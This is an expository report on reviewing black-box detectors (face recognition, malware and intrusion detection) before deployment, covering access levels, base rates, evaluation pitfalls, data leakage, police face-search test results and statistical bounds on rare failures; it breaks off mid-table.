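# Pre-deployment review of black-box models used in security decisions

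## Black-box models and the security decisions they inform

Many organisations use machine-learning models to separate threats from harmless things. A company's mail server scans attachments for malware, police cameras compare passing faces with a list of wanted people, and a stadium screens visitors for weapons. Each system uses a detector, a model that takes an input and returns a score or a label. Somebody then acts on the result by deleting the file, stopping the person or opening the bag. The organisation that acts has often bought or rented the detector and can judge it only by its outputs, so to that organisation it is a black box. Reviewing the detector before deployment means finding out how often and in what circumstances its outputs will be wrong.

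### Why a model is a black box

People use the term "black box" for situations that call for different remedies. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies it both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to proprietary ones. Her main example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether the police will arrest a person again after release. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and the company keeps its formula secret. Yet Rudin reports that three if-then rules, which use only age and the number of past crimes, predict rearrest equally well. A model's secrecy therefore doesn't show that the task needs a complicated model, and the owner could end that secrecy by publishing the formula.

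Publication would do much less for a deep neural network, the kind of model behind modern face recognition. An engineer can print all of its weights, the numbers set in training, and still be unable to explain why two photographs received similar scores. Rudin prefers interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and writes that she has not yet found an application that required a black box. She has worked mainly in healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability and finance, where the data often come as records with meaningful columns. She grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, the field that includes face matching. She also expects designers to build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy, but a police force choosing a face matcher can review only what vendors sell.

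A model can also be opaque because it runs on somebody else's computer. The customer sends an input over the internet and receives an answer, and the provider can change the system that produces those answers at any time. Such changes include new weights, a revised filter, different standing instructions, and a rule that routes some requests to another model (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026, *Silent Updates*). Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to general-purpose AI models. All nine attach version labels to their models, and seven publish quantitative safety results, but none publishes anything that lets an outsider confirm that the model now answering is the one in the test report. DeepSeek, one of the nine, has used the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind it several times.

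It is hard to tell from outside how often providers change their models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers queried 189 language-model services every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two companies declined to give details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly. A test of a remote model therefore describes the model as it was on the day of the test, whereas a detector on the buyer's own machines stays the same until somebody installs an update.

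### What a reviewer may see

What a reviewer can find depends on the access the vendor grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts this access into categories that have become useful shorthand.

Query access only lets a reviewer send inputs to a model and see its outputs, which is enough to run a test set or try to fool the model by hand. White-box access exposes the model's weights, its activations (the intermediate values that a particular input produces) and its gradients (how much the output would change if a weight or part of the input changed slightly). With gradients, a reviewer can calculate which small change to an image would most mislead the detector, whereas a reviewer with query access has to search by trial and error. Vendors sometimes grant part of this access, such as the probabilities behind each answer, which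 Casper and colleagues call grey-box access.

Documentation access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, covers information about the model's training data, its design, the vendor's internal tests, and how customers deploy it. It does not depend on the other two kinds of access. A vendor can fully document the training data while keeping the weights secret, or release the weights without describing the data. Buyers often have only query access, which Casper and colleagues argue is not enough for a rigorous audit.

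### From input to action

On 9 January 2026 the Metropolitan Police, London's largest force, ran live facial recognition for two and a half hours on North End in Croydon. The force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists an estimated 7,720 faces seen, a watchlist of 17,909 people, nine alerts (eight of them correct), and six arrests.

Each of those alerts followed a series of steps, which British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) describes for the force's own system. A camera captures a face. If the image is good enough, the software converts it into a template, a string of numbers representing the facial features, and compares it with the template of every person on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score. When a score passes the threshold, the software raises an alert and shows an operator the two pictures. The operator dismisses the alert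 or passes it on, and an officer decides whether to approach the person. The force forbids its staff to act on an alert alone.

In Croydon the threshold was 0.64. That number is a point on the software's own scale and does not necessarily mean a 64% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but also stops more innocent ones. Two forces that buy the same software and choose different thresholds therefore have different detectors for the purposes of review.

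The human steps at the end catch some errors and let others through. An operator's doubt about a match protects people only if it is enough to stop the process. On 23 February 2024, an alert near London Bridge station matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with a man on the watchlist who turned out to be his brother. The High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) recount in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* that the officers doubted whether Thompson was the man they wanted, but still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints.

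Other detectors follow the same steps but have different weak points. A malware detector computes a score from features of a file, such as the permissions that a phone app requests. If the score is above the threshold, the system may quarantine the file before anyone has looked at it. A weapons scanner turns sensor readings from a passing visitor into an alarm, and a guard searches the visitor's bag. The search resolves a false alarm in about a minute, but if the scanner misses a gun, the visitor carries it through the gate. A language model that sorts security alerts takes the output of other detectors and ranks it by urgency for an analyst. It may have no explicit threshold, but the alerts still at the bottom of the queue when the working day ends go unread, and one of them may be a real intrusion. US federal policy uses the term "high-impact AI" for systems whose output is a principal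 basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety, and the weapons scanner and the alert sorter may well be classified differently under that definition.

### Counting the errors

Suppose that a million people pass a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. The detector flags 90% of the people it should flag and 0.1% of the people it should not. The outcome looks like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
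|---|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not on the watchlist | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |
| Total | 1,009 | 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of inputs that are real threats, here 10 in a million. The detection rate is the share of real threats that the detector flags, here 9 of 10, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't flag, 1 of 10. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 1,000 of 999,990. Precision is the share of alarms that are real threats, here 9 of 1,009, or 0.9%. An officer who stops everyone the system flags will therefore stop more than 100 innocent people for each wanted person.

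If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When threats are rare, *b* is tiny and 1 − *b* is almost 1, so *f* makes up most of the denominator. A perfect detection rate would raise precision in the example only from 0.9% to 1%. For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 111,000. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem, since a camera that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999% of passers-by correctly.

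*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the base-rate problem in software that monitors computers for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small office whose machines write a million log records a day and suffer two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. The base rate is then 20 in a million. If the software catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 66%. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, precision falls to 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2% even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills also suggested to him that most people will have lost faith in a device by the time half of its alarms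 are false, though he noted that nobody had run the experiment for intrusion detection.

The argument depends on its assumed numbers, and some real systems do much better than the example. British Transport Police expect a false alarm rate of at most 0.1%, the rate in the table, in most settings. But the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in 2025, about 4 in a million. At that rate, the example would produce nine true alarms and four false ones, a precision of 69%. The base rate in Croydon was also far higher than in the example, with eight correct alerts among some 7,700 faces. But a low false alarm rate does not by itself make a detector useful. A trial on London's railways produced one false match in over 500,000 faces and no arrests directly from the technology, as Liang reports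 in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

Readers of such figures need to check the denominator, because "false alarm rate" can also mean the share of alarms that are false. Axelsson also uses it this way when he discusses the operators. In the worked example, that share is 99.1%, while the false alarm rate in the strict sense is 0.1%. British Transport Police count false alerts both when the software produces them and after the operator has dismissed the obvious errors. A vendor and a police force can therefore quote different rates for the same system and both be correct.

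### What is different about security

Rare conditions trouble medical screening as much as security screening, but security screening also faces adversaries who adapt to avoid detection. An attacker can test a malicious program against detectors, alter it, and release it once none raises an alarm. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) therefore tell evaluators to assume, in most cases, an adversary who studies the particular system and looks for its weaknesses. Yet in more than half of the 30 papers they reviewed, all from leading security conferences, they found an at least partly inadequate account of what an attacker might try.

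A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but people who use models for security decisions often can't find out whether the model was right. Police usually learn whether a facial recognition alert was correct, because an officer asks the person who they are, but when a wanted person walks past and no alert sounds, nobody finds out. The Metropolitan Police's system immediately deletes the biometric data of unmatched passers-by, which protects their privacy but also prevents anyone from checking for misses later. British Transport Police put staff volunteers on a test watchlist and count how often the system recognises them as they walk by. This method is sound, but the volunteers have no reason to hide their faces, so the measured detection rate is probably too high for people who do. Malware researchers also have trouble getting reliable labels. Arp and colleagues point out that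 many of them use labels from VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of antivirus products, and that those verdicts are not always consistent.

The people harmed by a facial recognition system's errors did not choose the system. Someone who dislikes a bank's credit model can try another bank, but a pedestrian in Croydon may not know that the camera is there, and almost everyone it scans is under no suspicion. The errors may also affect some groups more than others. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, eight of the ten false alerts that the Metropolitan Police counted in a year involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few to show whether the system is biased.

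A reviewer can use the following checks, some of which need nothing beyond query access:

- Performance tests run the detector on inputs whose true nature the reviewer knows, and count the errors.
- Statistical bounds turn that count into the highest failure rate that the results still allow.
- Robustness tests use inputs that are degraded, unusual or deliberately altered.
- Red-teaming sets people or programs to search for failures as an adversary would.
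- Inspection covers the vendor's documents and, with white-box access, the internals of the model.
- Field trials bring together the detector, its operators and live inputs, often starting in shadow mode, where the output affects no decision.
- Monitoring tracks changes after release, in the model or in the threats, that make earlier results misleading.

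## Measuring detection performance on test data

The most direct way to check a detector is to run it on inputs whose correct labels the reviewer already knows and count the errors. This requires only query access. The same detector's score can be excellent or mediocre depending on who chooses the inputs and the threshold, so the reviewer needs to settle both before seeing any results.

### Running a test through queries

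A company that wants to rent a malware detector for its mail server begins by writing down the operating domain, which is the range of inputs, places and conditions for which it might approve the detector. This could be every attachment that reaches its offices in Poland and Germany, including password-protected archives. The test will support a decision about those attachments only. If the company also wants to scan software that its staff download from the web, it needs a separate test with downloads.

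The company then collects labelled examples that the vendor has not seen. The vendor's sample files and well-known public collections are unsuitable because the vendor may have trained the detector on them. The safest source is the company's own mail from the weeks after the vendor released the version under test. Labelling that mail takes time, since antivirus products can give conflicting verdicts on a new file and change them later. Arp and colleagues advise researchers to wait until the labels settle and to check some of them by hand. They also advise keeping files with uncertain labels in the test, because removing them would leave mostly easy cases.

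The company next splits its examples in two and uses one half to choose a threshold that keeps false alarms at a level its analysts can handle. It records this threshold before scoring the other half, which it does only once. If it tried several thresholds on the second half and kept the best, it would be fitting the threshold to chance features of that sample, and the detector would probably do worse on next month's mail. Some services return only a label, in which case the vendor has already fixed the threshold and the company can only measure the resulting errors.

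Suppose the second half contains 1,000 malicious files and 10,000 harmless ones, and the detector flags 930 of the malicious files and 20 of the harmless ones. The miss rate is 7% and the false alarm rate is 0.2%. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 98% in the test, but only because the company included one malicious file for every ten harmless ones. If one in a thousand attachments in its everyday mail is malicious, precision will be about 32%. The company should therefore report both error rates at the chosen threshold and calculate precision from the share of malicious files it expects in use.

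### Who runs the test

The company in this example sends its files to the service and records the answers. It could instead hand the files to the vendor and wait for the scores.

Querying lets the buyer test the product that customers receive and see every answer first-hand. Its main drawback is that each query gives the vendor a test file, which the vendor can store and use to train the next version. The buyer therefore needs new files for every later test. A vendor that recognises the tester's account could also send that account's requests to a better model than other customers get. The buyer can make this harder by using an account that the vendor doesn't connect with the review and by mixing test files into ordinary traffic. Some data, such as custody photographs, may be too sensitive to send to an outside service.

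Giving the test data to the vendor saves the buyer work, and it may be the only choice when a product isn't yet on sale. But the buyer then has to trust the vendor. If the files include labels, the vendor can tune the detector until it gets them right. Without labels, the vendor's staff can still examine difficult files by hand, run a slower and more accurate model than the product, or try several configurations and send back the most plausible scores. They can also declare difficult files unreadable and exclude them from the results.

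A buyer who has the vendor run the test should withhold the labels, set a short deadline, and count an unreadable file as one that raised no alarm. Afterwards, the buyer can send a random tenth of the files through the live service. If those scores differ much from the vendor's scores for the same files, the vendor probably tested something other than the live service.

Some buyers can avoid both problems by running a copy of the software on their own machines, disconnected from the network. This keeps both the vendor's code and the test data secret. A large buyer may also have the leverage to make vendors compete in its own test environment. When the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, chose a new national face recognition system, it judged bidders partly on how their algorithms performed in such an environment, according to its *Summary* (2025) of tests on the winning product, made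 by Idemia.

### Ten common pitfalls

Researchers often overstate how well their models work, even when they have full access to them. Arp and colleagues listed ten pitfalls and checked 30 conference papers for them.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the inputs that the detector will meet. |
| Label inaccuracy | Some of the "true" labels are wrong, or change later. |
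| Data snooping | The model learns from information that it would not have in practice, such as test files or later attacks. |
| Spurious correlations | The model separates threats from harmless inputs by an accident of the data, such as the network the attacks came from. |
| Biased parameter selection | The developers tune the threshold or other settings on the test data. |
| Inappropriate baseline | Nobody compares the model properly with simpler methods. |
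| Inappropriate performance measures | The reported score hides errors that matter in use. |
| Base-rate fallacy | The authors interpret error rates without considering how rare attacks are. |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tries the system in realistic conditions or discusses its practical limits. |
| Inappropriate threat model | The authors neglect attacks on the model itself. |

Two people reviewed each paper independently, and a third helped settle disputes. The reviewers decided doubtful cases in the authors' favour but still found at least three pitfalls in every paper. Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers at least partly and data snooping 73%, while lab-only evaluation and poor performance measures each affected more than half. The papers discussed only 22% of these problems. Arp and colleagues then surveyed the papers' authors and received 49 replies, which covered 13 of the papers.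 All 49 respondents agreed that their own work might suffer from at least one pitfall.

Thirty papers are a small sample, and they describe academic work rather than commercial products. But vendors' figures are unlikely to be more reliable, since vendors have more to gain from flattering results and don't have to pass peer review.

Arp and colleagues also reran several published systems to see how much a pitfall can change a result. In one experiment they trained Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores. It caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, it caught 84.6%. The miss rate more than quadrupled, but overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the five features that counted most towards a verdict of "harmless" was the web address of Google's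 store, so Drebin had partly learned to recognise where an app came from.

A reviewer with query access can't see which features a detector uses, but can test whether it relies on where the files came from. If the detection rate falls when the harmless and malicious test files come from the same source, the detector has probably learned to use differences between the sources.

It is also useful to run a simple method on the same test data. Arp and colleagues compared a neural network that looks for security flaws in source code with a linear model that had about one-eighteenth as many parameters. At a false alarm rate of 2.9%, the network found 81.8% of the flaws and the linear model found 96.3%. The two models had almost identical AUCs (0.984 and 0.986), a common score that combines performance at all thresholds, so a buyer who saw only that score would have missed the difference.

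Kitsune, a detector of network intrusions, found 88.2% of the malicious packets in a recording of malware spreading through a network of three PCs and nine smart devices, with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. A rule that only counted packets in a ten-second window found 99.6%. The recorded attack was so conspicuous that a trivial method could find it, so a high score on this recording is weak evidence that a detector would protect a real network.

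Differences between tests may also explain why researchers disagree about which kind of model detects intrusions best. In *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, Le (2026) found one comparison that ranked random forests, a fairly simple method, first with 99.9% accuracy, and two others that ranked different kinds of neural network first. Le attributes the contradiction mainly to differences in test design, which can change a score by more than the gaps between the models.

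Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson warned in 2010 that laboratory results in intrusion detection might not carry over to real networks. Real traffic is so varied that a threshold chosen in the laboratory may produce far more alarms elsewhere. They also described a "semantic gap". Many intrusion detectors look for unusual traffic, which is often harmless, for example when an office starts using a new backup service. Laboratory recordings contain few such harmless changes, so they make unusual traffic seem a more reliable sign of an attack than it is.

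### When test data leak into training

Engineers often call data snooping "leakage", and developers can cause it by accident. Some researchers calculate how common each word or code fragment is across a whole collection before they set the test files aside, so information about those files reaches the model before testing. Others use the full collection to decide which outliers to remove. Public test sets leak more slowly, as researchers learn what is in them and design methods that happen to suit them. Arp and colleagues therefore recommend adding more recent data to any test on a well-known set.

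A buyer can look for leakage by comparing the detector's score on public data with its score on private data from the same period. A much higher score on the public data suggests leakage, although the private data may simply be harder.

Malware changes quickly, which makes it easy to include future information in a detector's training data by mistake. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *TESSERACT*, using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They rebuilt the Drebin detector and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features.

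Researchers often test such detectors by cross-validation. They shuffle all the apps, divide them into ten parts, train on nine parts and test on the tenth, then repeat the process until every part has served as the test. Shuffling ignores dates. Malware comes in families of close variants, and a detector that has trained on one variant will easily recognise the others. In real use, new families appear after training has finished. Kan and colleagues call this problem temporal bias. By spatial bias they mean an unrealistic ratio of malicious to harmless apps. They propose three rules to remove both:

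- Every training item must be older than every test item.
- Within each period of the test, malicious and harmless items must come from the same dates. Otherwise the model may learn to tell old apps from new ones.
- The share of malware in the test must be close to its share in the real world.

Following these rules, they trained both detectors on apps from 2014 and scored them separately in each of the next 48 months. The monthly score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, which is 1 for a perfect detector. To summarise how well a detector holds up, they use a measure called area under time, or AUT. If *P*ₖ is the score in month *k* and *N* is the number of months, then

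AUT = (1 / (*N* − 1)) × Σ (*P*ₖ + *P*ₖ₊₁) / 2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1.

The area under time (AUT) is the average height of a line drawn through the monthly scores. Scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three successive months average 0.7 over the first interval and 0.5 over the second, so the AUT is 0.6.

With cross-validation, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. Once the researchers enforced the rules, Drebin's AUT over four years was 0.50 and DeepDrebin's was 0.49. They also raised the cross-validation score to 0.98 for both detectors by making 90% of the apps malicious in both training and testing.

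Drebin's performance fell steeply over the four years, which the average does not show. Its AUT was 0.75 over the first three months and 0.14 over the last three. Over the whole period, it detected only 39% of malware on average. A developer could raise that figure by accepting more false alarms. When Drebin was trained on a mix with 95% malware, its average detection rate rose to 75%, but its false alarms over the four years rose from 3,201 to 48,891.

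These results understate the performance of products that receive regular updates, because nobody retrained the detectors during the four years. They may also overstate detection performance in general, because Kan and colleagues left out apps that only one to three antivirus engines had flagged. These apps made up about 9% of the source collection and are probably among the hardest to classify. Arp and colleagues warn against this kind of omission. The 10% share of malware is also uncertain, since the estimates that Kan and colleagues cite run from 6% to 16%. A buyer who is similarly unsure of the share should report precision for the whole range.

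A buyer may never learn when a vendor's training data end, but it can still make sure the test files are newer by using only files that first appeared after the detector's release. It can also report the results by month instead of as one total.

### NIST's tests of face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests closed face recognition software from developers around the world. The developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them as black boxes on photographs that it keeps private. It charges nothing and publishes the results. In *Face Recognition*, a talk about the programme, Grother (2026) said that the tests are benchmarks and that NIST does not certify products.

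Some of the tests check whether two photographs show the same person, as a passport gate does. Others search for one face in a gallery of many. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* describes the search test. To measure misses, NIST searches for people who are in the gallery and counts the searches in which the right person's match score is below the threshold. To measure false alarms, it searches for people who are not in the gallery and counts the searches in which anyone's score reaches the threshold.

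By March 2026, developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the two-photograph test. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes one from Iris ID that ranked just above the middle. In its best category, it missed 1.08% of matching pairs of border photographs at a false match rate of one in a million. The false match rate applies to each comparison, so a camera that compared each passer-by with 18,000 wanted people at that rate would raise a false alarm for nearly 2% of passers-by.

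In the search test, one of NEC's algorithms had a miss rate of 0.15% in July 2024, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm came first in most of the search scenarios.

A buyer can use such results to draw up a shortlist, but they don't predict performance on a particular street. Grother says a search should succeed if the algorithm is recent and among the leading ones, the database contains a reasonably recent photograph of the person, and the image is free of manipulation and serious quality problems. He also warns that very low resolution can make different people look alike to an algorithm, so a blurred picture may cause false alarms as well as misses.

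Keeping test data private doesn't rule out leakage. A developer who submits repeated versions can keep the changes that improve the score, gradually fitting the algorithm to photographs that nobody outside NIST has seen. Adding new photographs reduces that risk. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025) reported that NIST had closed its face tests until September 2025 to update its computers and add new datasets.

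NIST also compares error rates between groups, using country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. For one algorithm, the false alarm rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women, and about 19 times higher for West African women. The gallery's makeup explains part of the East Asian difference, because it held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, giving the algorithm more than three times as many chances to confuse one East Asian woman with another. But it held only 10,675 West African women, so group size alone can't explain their higher rate. NIST cautions that these rates apply only to this gallery.

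### Police face search in Britain

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for an unknown suspect's face. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the Cognitec software they use. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran the test.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test that used photographs of 401 volunteers, who came from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White people. The testers ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose picture was in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers whose picture was not. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the first group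 of searches. But without a threshold it also returns candidates when the right person is absent, so the testers repeated the analysis at several thresholds.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
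| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

A seller could truthfully quote a detection rate of 99.8% and a false alarm rate of zero from this test, but the two figures come from different thresholds. The differences between groups also depend on the threshold. At 0.90, there were no false alarms for anyone, but the software found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of White volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. At 0.80, it found nearly everyone, but the false alarm rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

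The Home Office states that, at the setting police use, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the gallery. In the table, the detection rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are wide. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that forces pressed to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

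The false alarm rates in the table would probably be higher with the real database, which is about a hundred times larger than the test gallery. If false alarms grow in proportion to the number of photographs, a rate of 0.2% becomes roughly 20%. The volunteers' photographs were also mostly clear, while police often search with stills from security cameras.

A false match in this kind of search harms someone in the database, whom police may then investigate. Which groups are harmed most depends partly on whose faces the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates when the searches covered all groups equally. When the testers adjusted the mix of searches to match police arrests, that share fell to 9%. Officers have to check every candidate by eye before acting, and the test did not measure how many errors they catch.

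The results apply to version 5.5 of the software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that Cognitec had already reached version 5.9, and the company says its upgrades greatly reduced the bias. The Home Office has bought the Idemia algorithm as a replacement and says it can run at settings with no significant variation between groups. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

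The National Physical Laboratory has also tested software for live cameras. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of the same volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff. At a threshold of 55, on a scale specific to this product, the software recognised 89% of them. The rate varied from 84% to 93% between filming days, slightly more than it varied between demographic groups.

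With a watchlist of 180,000 people, the false alarm rate at that threshold was 0.17%. The testers expect it to fall in proportion to the size of the list, to about 1 in 5,700 for a list of 18,000. At the lower threshold of 50, they expect a rate of 0.27% for Black women with the same list. This is well above the 0.1% limit that police guidance suggests for most situations, and the testers judged the software inequitable at that setting.

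At a threshold of 55, they judged the software equitable because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But it produced only seven false alerts at that setting, all involving just three volunteers, none of whom was White. With so few people affected, the test could easily have missed a real difference between the groups.

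## How many tests support a claim about rare failures

The police face search software that the National Physical Laboratory tested raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.90 in 3,914 searches for people who were absent from the gallery. Its actual false alarm rate may still be above zero, because software that averages one false alarm in 5,000 such searches would raise none in a test of this size almost half the time. A reviewer therefore needs an upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate still consistent with the results at a stated level of confidence.

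### A clean record

If a detector fails on a share *p* of inputs, its probability of passing *n* independent, randomly chosen tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A detector that fails on one input in 100 has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row and a 5% chance of passing 299.

To find the bound at 95% confidence, the reviewer looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have a probability of exactly 5%:

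(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,914 clean searches it gives 0.077%, or about 1 in 1,300.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, for self-driving cars, that "95% confidence" means there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures if the true failure rate were above the bound. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound. That probability would also depend on what the reviewer had reason to believe before the test.

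| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Tests for 95% confidence if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion |

Reviewers usually have many harmless inputs but few real threats to test with, so they can often bound the false alarm rate much more tightly than the miss rate. More than three million faces passed the Metropolitan Police's cameras in 2025. But to show that the system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 wanted people, people on the watchlist would have to walk past 2,995 times and be recognised every time, and the deployment in Croydon produced only eight correct alerts.

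A reviewer who insists on a perfect record will also turn away good detectors. Suppose the tolerable failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and a detector's true rate is half that. It has only a 22% chance of passing 2,995 tests in a row. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a standard formula for a fairer test. If *p*₀ is the tolerable rate and *p* the rate that the reviewer expects,

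*n* ≥ (*z*₁√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p*₀ − *p*)².

Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the accepted risks of rejecting a good detector and approving a bad one. With risks of 20% and 5% (*z*₁ = 0.84, *z*₂ = 1.64), the reviewer needs about 20,000 tests and can allow about 12 failures. Limiting the vendor's risk of wrongful rejection therefore takes nearly seven times as many tests.

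### When some tests fail

The Clopper-Pearson bound extends the same reasoning to a test with *k* failures. It is the rate at which the probability of seeing *k* or fewer failures in *n* tests would be exactly 5%:

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed from *j* = 0 to *k*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* tests out of *n*. Statistical software finds the answer as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*. When failures are rare, the bound is about 3.0/*n* for no failures, 4.7/*n* for one, 6.3/*n* for two and 10.5/*n* for five.

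The malware detector in the earlier example missed 70 of 1,000 malicious files and flagged 20 of 10,000 harmless ones, so the upper bounds are 8.5% on its miss rate and 0.29% on its false alarm rate. If both rates were at their bounds, its precision in everyday mail would be 24% instead of 32%. The Metropolitan Police had 12 false alerts in three million faces, which gives an upper bound of about 6.5 false alerts per million faces.

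*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to decide whether to accept control software that vendors deliver as a black box. It rejects the more familiar "plus or minus" margin based on the normal curve because, when the failure rate is near zero, that margin misses the true rate far more often than it should. If the tests produce no failures, the margin has zero width.

A reviewer has to set the rules before testing. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying a system only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than a limit the authorities have already published. The reviewer must also choose the number of tests in advance, unless they use a method designed for repeated looks at the data. Checking the bound after every batch and stopping as soon as it is low enough gives a bad detector many chances to pass. If the vendor repairs the detector after a failure,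 the reviewer must restart the count, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

The record should list misses and false alarms separately. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that logs that show only that a safety monitor made an error, not which kind, can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to interpret them cautiously.

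### How much a clean result should change a reviewer's mind

Developers of language models often test them with a fixed set of harmful requests and report how many received a harmful answer. AdvBench, one widely used set, has 520 requests. If a model answers none of them harmfully, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or 1 in 174, as Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur then asks how much such a result should change beliefs about the model. The same question applies to a detector that has missed nothing in testing.

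Suppose the model is either unacceptable, with a failure rate *p*, or acceptable, with a lower rate *rp*. After *n* clean tests, the reviewer should multiply the odds that it is unacceptable by

Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]ⁿ.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds that a model is unacceptable, within a given testing budget. If an unacceptable model fails 1 time in 1,000 and an acceptable one fails 1 time in 2,000, then 520 tests without a failure multiply those odds by 0.77. A reviewer who began with even odds would still put the chance of an unacceptable model at 43%.

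To bring the odds down to a fraction τ of their starting value, the evaluator needs

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)] ≈ −ln τ / (*p*(1 − *r*)).

| Failure rate if unacceptable | Clean tests to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
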